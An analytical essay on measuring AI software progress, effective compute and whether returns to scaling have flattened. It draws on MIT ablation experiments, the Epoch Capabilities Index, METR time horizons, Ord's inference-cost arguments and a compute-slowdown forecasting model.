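*Software progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It includes better data as well as better algorithms. If developers can match last year's best model with a third of the compute, software progress is threefold a year. A training run of 10²⁵ operations with this year's methods then achieves as much as one of 3 × 10²⁵ operations with last year's.

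Researchers call that larger number *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from software progress. It puts all three causes of progress on one scale:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × software progress.

Software progress is by far the hardest of the three to measure. Most estimates compare released models by their training compute, test scores and release dates. One approach is to pick a level of ability and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time. Another is to fit a statistical model relating ability to compute and time across the whole dataset.

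Ho collected the main estimates, including those from two studies he co-wrote in 2024 and 2025. The others came from 2025 studies by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Study | Software progress per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
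| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The threefold estimate from 2024 describes pre-training between 2012 and 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The newer studies include some of the gains from later stages of training. Ho's best guess in February 2026, counting all stages, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold.

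Scher's estimates, which have a median of 16-fold, measure how quickly later models catch up with an existing capability. Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That 3% excludes the teacher's own training, which distillation depends on. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does little to help the leading developer reach a new one.

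Estimating the rate of progress in methods from a single pair of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year. The error comes from counting a difference between two companies' methods at about the same time as a month of progress.

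Parker Whitfill criticised the 2024 study for a related reason. Its statistical model assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. But a laboratory's methods may affect how much compute it uses. If laboratories with better methods also train larger models, the study attributes some of the effect of those methods to compute and underestimates software progress, whereas it overestimates progress if better methods let laboratories make do with smaller models. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and acknowledges that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his study found.

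Comparing models that used equal compute avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. Ho used the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models to estimate how much extra compute GPT-3 would have needed to match its score. This estimate implies software progress of two- to fivefold a year, or between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over the five years. However, the comparison uses only one exam, and developers may have tuned newer models to do well on such exams.

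*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates of similar size. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Another study estimated about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The evidence as a whole supports software progress of several-fold a year, but not a more precise figure.

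### Testing methods one at a time

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the compute themselves, so they don't have to separate its effect from the quality of a laboratory's methods. Hans Gundlach's team at MIT ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which inventions led to the software progress of 2012 to 2023. They began with *ablations*, in which researchers remove one component from a working system and measure how much worse it gets.

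The system was a small Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that almost all current language models use. Gundlach's team replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers inside the network before each step of calculation instead of after | 1.87-fold |
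| A better rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67-fold |
| A better way to represent word order | 1.44-fold |
| A better formula inside each node | 1.17-fold |
| A better schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | less than 1.05-fold |

Four changes made since 2017 together saved only 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying their individual savings, as most studies of software progress do, gives 3.55-fold. Gundlach's team compare this to putting a Ford Model T's engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. A test that swaps one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each invention contributed.

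Before the Transformer, the leading design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. At this small scale, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. Published estimates suggest that *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token, reduce compute by a further factor of about 2, better datasets by about 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens by about 1.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 76-fold. Ho's 2024 estimate for the same period was about 22,000-fold, roughly 290 times larger.

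### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach's team attribute most of that gap to model size. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each design.

| Design | Compute exponent for reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The newer components barely changed the exponent, so they save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer made loss fall faster with compute, so the benefit grows as models get larger. With compute C, reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.089) for a Transformer with older components and C^(−0.067) for an LSTM. To match that Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^1.33. The ratio between the two amounts is the Transformer's advantage. It grows in proportion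 to C^0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles it, even if nobody invents anything new.

The other change of this kind was the move from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text to Chinchilla's. The two gave similar results at the scales Kaplan tested, but following Kaplan's advice at larger scales wasted a growing share of the compute. Gundlach's team then projected the gains to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

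| Source of the gain | Saving in compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes in the tally | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

That total is equivalent to software progress of about 2.1-fold a year. Two inventions account for 88% of it. Both can also help at smaller scales, so we can't assume that the whole 88% depended on more compute. A better measure of that dependence is how much a developer would have gained without access to larger runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total improvement was only about 20-fold, or 37% of the full gain on a logarithmic scale. The other 63% appeared only when developers used the same inventions in much larger runs, so part of the apparent progress in methods depended on growth in compute.

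The measured rate of software progress therefore also depends on the starting point. A series of increasingly large, modern mixture-of-experts models seems to show software progress of about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The same models, with the same number of new ideas, show none when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the study assumes that mixture-of-experts saves a constant factor of two.

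### How far the results stretch

The main weakness is that the experiments were far smaller than the models they are meant to explain. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Applying the results at the 2023 level means extrapolating by a factor of more than 60,000.

Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated total gain over that range. Gundlach's team varied the difference in exponents between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two inventions whose benefit grows with scale still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so that conclusion is less sensitive to the slope than the total is.

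Researchers have also spent far less time tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. A well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the experiments suggest, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, so the gain from abandoning it is partly hypothetical.

Other evidence suggests that the study understates how much the gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers on mixture-of-experts designs. One estimates a sevenfold saving in compute at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. Gundlach's team assumed a constant twofold saving. Both papers find that the saving grows with compute, though at different rates.

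Forethought also estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017 to 2025, better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 155. With the actual growth in compute, the factor was 21,400. These estimates use an earlier version of the MIT results. Algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months with constant compute, compared with about every 7 months with growing compute. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the measured progress therefore depended on growing compute.

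### Better data

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could raise efficiency as quickly as the highest estimates suggest. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make it about a million times more efficient. The two models differ in several ways, but their designs are still recognisably similar.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) instead attributes most algorithmic progress to better training data. Early language models learned from largely unsorted web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and add *synthetic data*, which is text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want the new model to perform. They have also spent a great deal on this work. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has reported revenue of more than $1 billion.

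The MIT experiments could not test this explanation, because every model was trained on text from the same collection. Loss is also a poor way to compare datasets, because a model trained on textbooks may predict random web pages worse than one trained on such pages, yet answer exam questions better. Gundlach's team estimated from earlier research that most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though one newer dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Their estimate does not cover synthetic data or distillation.

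If software progress comes mainly from using a few inventions at larger scales, it should slow when training runs stop growing, but if it comes mainly from better data, it can continue. As Ho argues, progress in 2025 seems to fit the data explanation better, because capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute. But reinforcement learning also spread that year, and Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more than in 2022 to 2024.

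The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helped models trained with little compute but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If that is right, experiments on small models exaggerate how much filtering helps at the frontier. Synthetic data may behave differently, and figures for training compute usually leave out the compute needed to train and run the model that generates it.

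### How much of the growth spending accounts for

Economists call the division of growth among its inputs *growth accounting*. Given that spending is rising 3.5-fold a year and chip price-performance 1.49-fold, each input's share of AI progress depends on the estimate of software progress.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Spending | Cheaper chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
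| 2.1-fold (MIT experiments) | 11-fold | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 16-fold | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 52-fold | 32% | 10% | 58% |

Spending's share of the growth would be 53% if software progress were 2-fold a year, the low end of Ho's interval, and 23% if it were 50-fold, the high end. On either estimate, spending is a large part of the growth but well short of all of it. Even with no software progress, spending would account for only 76%, because chips would still be getting cheaper.

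These are shares of the growth in effective compute, and they are also shares of progress only if every doubling of effective compute improves the technology by the same amount. That is a reasonable approximation for some measures of ability. Ho suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the logarithm of the length of task that an AI agent can complete. It would be a poor one for an exam score close to its maximum.

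The table also treats the three causes as independent, as if freezing spending would leave software progress unchanged. The MIT results contradict this. If half of measured software progress comes from using existing methods at larger scales, as in Forethought's comparison, then that half should be attributed to growth in compute, three quarters of which came from spending.

| Software progress per year | Spending's share if the causes are independent | Spending's share if half of software progress needs growing compute |
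|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 52% | 64% |
| 3-fold | 46% | 61% |
| 10-fold | 32% | 54% |

The correction matters most when measured software progress is fast, because there is more of it to reassign. It raises spending's share to more than half in every row. But the one-half figure comes mostly from one invention, the Transformer. Progress since then may depend less on scale, especially if better data has driven it.

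The calculation also leaves out the cost of finding better methods, so the software column doesn't show how much progress developers would get for free. OpenAI spent billions of dollars a year on research compute, most of it outside final training runs, and it also paid researchers. If better methods get harder to find, as the idea production function implies when β is positive, software progress will slow unless research budgets keep growing.

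Some software gains also shift costs from training to use. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, improved results on some tests of science and mathematics about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. But they use much more *inference compute*, the computation a trained model needs to answer a question. Counting only training compute treats the whole tenfold gain as software progress and leaves out the higher cost of every answer.

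These omissions matter most for years such as 2025. Suppose training compute only doubled in a year, while price-performance rose 1.49-fold and software improved tenfold. Spending on the training run would then account for 10% of the growth in effective compute. A sceptic could fairly reply that the laboratory had spent its extra money on experiments, data and inference instead, and that the results appear in the calculation as software progress.

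## Testing whether returns have fallen below the earlier trend

When a laboratory moves money from training runs to experiments, data and inference, a chart of progress against training compute makes its returns look better than they are. A fair test for flattening has to count all the effort. It also needs a measure of ability without a ceiling, which rules out exams like MMLU. The quantity to compare is

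gain per tenfold = gain over a period ÷ log₁₀(growth in effort over that period).

Returns have flattened if this figure is lower now than before. A low figure alone doesn't show that, because a technology may have had poor returns from the start.

### The "wall" reports of 2024 and 2025

Bloomberg's story about Orion in November 2024 was one of several reports that larger training runs were disappointing. Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series* that unnamed employees of leading laboratories were telling journalists their attempts to go well beyond GPT-4's size had brought only modest gains, perhaps too small to justify releasing the models. He suspected that a shortage of good training text was the cause, and said the scaling laws might still hold with enough data.

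The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, drew a broader conclusion, writing that month that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Sam Altman disagreed, posting that "there is no wall". The next year, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of its predecessor, but soon withdrew it. After GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. He had thought it possible that AI agents would be handling eight-hour software tasks by then, but GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. Even so, the length of task that agents could complete was growing faster than its earlier trend, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer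 run.

Forecasts then began to be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best agents would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated limit of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous record holder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, although the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's limit ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

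All of this concerns progress per year or per model release. Nobody in the argument had divided the gains by the effort behind them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single ability score, is one of the few measures suitable for that calculation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula:

score on a benchmark = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)).

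Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model scores 27% if its ability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its ability is two units above. Ability has no maximum, because new, harder benchmarks can keep extending the scale.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 5).

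| | ECI points per year | Tenfold steps of training compute per year | ECI points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 0.7 | 20 |

The second figure is more than twice the first, whereas it would be lower if deep learning had flattened. If frontier training compute grew less than fivefold in 2025, as the public evidence suggests, the true gain per tenfold increase in compute was even higher.

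The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because developers have put their best work into reasoning models since 2024. The slower progress of other models may partly reflect neglect. The calculation also attributes all improvement to training compute, including gains from better algorithms and data. Returns to compute alone could therefore have fallen while faster progress in methods hid the decline.

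The bigger problem is that the denominator leaves out some of the effort behind reasoning models, which go through extra reinforcement learning and use far more inference compute for each answer. Total effort would have had to grow about 43-fold a year, instead of fivefold, to bring the recent gain down to the older 9 points per tenfold increase in effort. The switch to reasoning models did involve increases of this size.

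Lewis also points out that the index has no natural unit. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. Rescaling is harmless by itself, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But the relative size of the steps also depends on the assumption that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. Lewis grants that using another plausible curve would leave the broad picture much the same.

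His more serious worry is that researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models they expect to see next, so the tests change along with the models. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the old ones did, models would move from low scores to high ones faster, and only the assumption about the curve would keep the index from showing this as faster progress. The acceleration of 2024 could be partly an artefact of this narrowing. For the narrowing to hide flattening, though, a point on the index would have to represent less than 43% (6/14) of the ability it used to.

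### METR's time horizons

METR's measure at least has a meaningful unit, the working time of a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, which is usually several times less than the human time.

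METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models passed in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, uses much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handles tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate in 2025 was seven months.

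| | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Doublings per tenfold of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 estimate | 7 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The last column assumes that training compute grew fivefold a year throughout. If so, a tenfold increase in compute used to come with tasks about 5 times as long, and now comes with tasks about 27 times as long.

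The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the older tasks, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time. The latest figures are less certain because most of the human times in the new set are estimates rather than measurements.

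The same proportional increase in the horizon can also mean different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the earlier trend look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the recent speed-up, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

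Lewis argues that the horizon and the ECI show essentially the same trend on different vertical scales, so they are not independent evidence. The horizon grows roughly exponentially with a model's total score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in scores produces an exponential rise in hours. The choice of scale greatly affects how large an advance appears. If ability were proportional to hours, the seven-hour step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier AI progress.

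Both measures are also weighted towards work that a computer can check. METR added some tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes, however, that every model's designs had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas METR rated those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

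Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's own research work is 33 times shorter than the one extrapolated for the same model from the ECI and METR's chart, and that at Google it is 41 times shorter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its index.

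These results are good reasons not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. They are weaker evidence of flattening, which requires a fall over time. Naam does find that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, but four months is a short period and there is no earlier trend on internal work to compare it with. OpenAI's own figures show a large gain, with agents completing an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

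Some of the effort behind the recent speed-up may come from AI itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI assistance probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic, though it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. AI agents that do research use inference compute, which a chart of training compute leaves out too.

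### Ord's case that recent gains come from inference

Ord has made the most detailed argument that the missing effort explains the gains. In his account, progress from larger pre-training runs stalled after GPT-4, and developers kept the trend going by using more compute for reinforcement learning and for letting models write much longer chains of reasoning before answering.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord first compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. When both wrote answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better on a school mathematics competition. Most of its advantage appeared when it wrote about 30 times as much. Its extra training had raised the total training cost by perhaps 1%, but getting the full benefit multiplied the cost of every answer by 30. Unlike the training cost,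 this cost can't be spread over more customers, because it recurs with each answer.

He then compares the two kinds of compute using the charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times the inference compute raised the model's accuracy on the mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart, which continues from o1 to its successor o3, fits this estimate, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold.

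The returns are poor partly because the model learns so little from each operation. In pre-training it gets a correction for every token, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

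Reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap to scale up at first, because developers had been spending so little on it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training cost. He estimated that another million-fold increase would bring an improvement similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. He expected one or two more cheap jumps, after which most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

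Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, consisting mainly of a few charts from one company for one kind of exam. Ord also has to guess how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so GPT-5's fit with his rule is weak evidence for the rule.

Taken at face value, the charts still don't show flattening. To allow for the exam's ceiling, we can measure progress by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning roughly doubled that ratio, both in the o1 chart and over the longer range that includes o3. Returns per tenfold increase were poor throughout, but they didn't get worse. Each increase did cost more than the last, which is a budget problem.

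His premise about pre-training also looks dated, since the sharp fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss in 2026 suggests that pre-training, the oldest source of gains, has started to contribute again.

Ord's estimates can fill in some of the effort missing from the ECI calculation. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 28 points in two years. Suppose that over those two years training compute grew 25-fold, reinforcement learning doubled the resulting total, and answers became 30 times as long.

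| Effort counted | Growth over two years | ECI points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 25-fold | 20 |
| Also reinforcement learning | 50-fold | 16 |
| Also longer answers | 1,500-fold | 9 |

When everything is included, each tenfold increase yields a gain of 9 points, the same as for non-reasoning models. By this measure, the apparent improvement in returns disappears, but returns have not fallen below the earlier trend.

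The last row assumes that answers became 30 times as long, a figure that comes from one pair of models. If they had become 300 times as long, the gain would be under 7 points per tenfold increase, and returns would have flattened. But the table also counts a tenfold increase in inference as equal to a tenfold increase in training, although Ord cites estimates that it takes 1,000 times the inference to match 100 times the training. Weighting inference that way would raise the gain to about 10 or 11 points. The sceptics' claim therefore depends on how fast inference per answer has grown at the frontier, which developers mostly don't disclose.

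### Whether agents cost more per hour of work

Ord raised the same doubt about METR's chart. He estimates that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold, so agents may complete longer tasks mainly because their users pay for more computation. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he proposes tracking the *hourly cost*, which is the price of having an agent attempt a task at the limit of its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. If an agent's horizon is two hours and attempting a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

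METR could not give Ord these figures directly, because it runs each model until extra computation stops helping, and sometimes far beyond that, so its total spending overstates what the performance requires. Ord instead read the costs off a chart METR published alongside GPT-5, which shows how each model's horizon grows as the budget per task rises. Human software engineers on the same chart cost about $120 an hour.

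| Model | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its performance starts to level off |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and it failed half the time at those lengths. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord saw as moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend.

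He acknowledged several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date. OpenAI's models make costs appear to rise most steeply, but their prices were estimates based on o1, an expensive older model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

The method also tends to overstate costs. A model's horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so a model may reach a two-hour horizon partly through a few successes on tasks of four or eight hours. The budget per task has to be large enough for those longer tasks, so dividing it by two hours makes the work look more expensive than it was.

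Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to the underlying idea. A person also charges more for a day's work than for an hour's, but that doesn't mean the person has become less productive. Progress comes from heavier spending on inference only if the agent's cost rises as a share of what a human would cost for the same task.

| | Task length | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
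|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| New model, case A | 8 hours | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| New model, case B | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

The total cost rises in both cases. In case A the new model is better, since the old one could not do eight-hour tasks at that hourly rate. In case B, some of the gain may come from spending ten times as much on each hour of work. It would therefore be useful to chart the longest task that agents can complete for, say, 5% of the human cost. If that time horizon keeps growing as fast as METR's headline figure, higher spending on inference can't be driving the trend.

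Prices for a fixed level of ability suggest improvement. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices of running benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen remarkably fast. They also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Both can be true, because the first model to reach a new level may be very expensive to run and a cheaper one may match it a year later. In that case, Ord is right that new abilities arrive before they are affordable, but the delay need not grow.

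### What some results of 2026 cost

Three achievements from 2026 show how differently ability and spending can combine.

| Result | Reported resources |
|---|---|
| 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics | under $3 each on average |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | 60 hours, about $100,000 |
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | about 10,000 agents for 88 hours |

The physics result is the clearest case of more ability per dollar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished, well-defined problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time would cost $960, while the model's answers cost about $3 each, or around 0.3% as much. Even if the typical problem took an expert only one hour, the model would cost less than 3% as much. Heavy spending on inference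 therefore can't explain the result. The $3 excludes the cost of training the model, which OpenAI spreads over all its users.

HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The 60 hours of computing cost $100,000, which is a lot for a run of that length but would pay for only about five months of one person's work at $120 an hour. Cryptographers had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so the discovery was probably cheap compared with human work, though nobody knows how much more human effort it would have taken.

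The Navier–Stokes solution took far more computation. The figures reported in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) come to 880,000 agent-hours for OpenAI's agents, equivalent to one agent running continuously for about a century. If an agent-hour cost $1 to $10, a range assumed only to give a sense of scale, the total would be roughly $0.9 million to $9 million. Human ideas may be another uncounted input. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

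This result depended more on the quantity of computing than the other two did, but money alone would probably not have produced it two years earlier. In METR's chart, every model's performance eventually levelled off as its budget grew, and the older models levelled off on much shorter tasks. If a model gets stuck after an hour's worth of work, most of ten thousand copies of it will get stuck too. A newer model can use a large budget to get results that an older one could not reach with any budget. Ability and spending therefore multiply each other, and we can't tell from a single success how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to give an older model the same 880,000 agent-hours, or test the new one with a hundredth of them.

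## Estimating what slower spending growth would do

No leading AI laboratory has held its spending flat for long enough to show the effect on its models, so any estimate has to come from a theory of how spending turns into progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model of this kind for METR's time horizon. In this model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

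### A model in which progress follows compute

The time horizon, H, depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from software progress:

H = F(A × C).

Software progress follows the idea production function, but Whitfill and colleagues use an unusual measure of research effort. They count only *experimental compute*, E, the computation a laboratory uses to test new methods. In the main version of the model, the number of researchers doesn't affect progress, as would be true if researchers always had more ideas than they had the chips to test. Once growth is steady, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

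The form of F comes from history. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon grew at a steady rate, and so did compute. In this model, both can be true only if a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Everything in front of g is constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Those values give the following yearly growth:

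| | If compute grows 5-fold | If its growth rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experimental compute | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Software progress | 4.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Effective compute | 23-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Time horizon | 4.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 5.8 months | 11.7 months |

Slower compute growth does its damage twice, once through smaller training runs and once through slower research.

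The historical trends can't confirm this, for the same reason they couldn't confirm Rescher's law. The horizon and compute both grew exponentially, so they would look proportional whatever the relationship between them.

### The check on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for cases where compute varied but methods did not. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are families of language models, and each company used nearly the same methods for every size in its family. If the model is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

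With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points. The data covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the horizons levelled off somewhat at the highest levels. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest had relatively little text for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a compute-optimal model would have needed to reach the same loss. With that adjustment, the single slope explained 94.9% of the variation. The slope was 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same.

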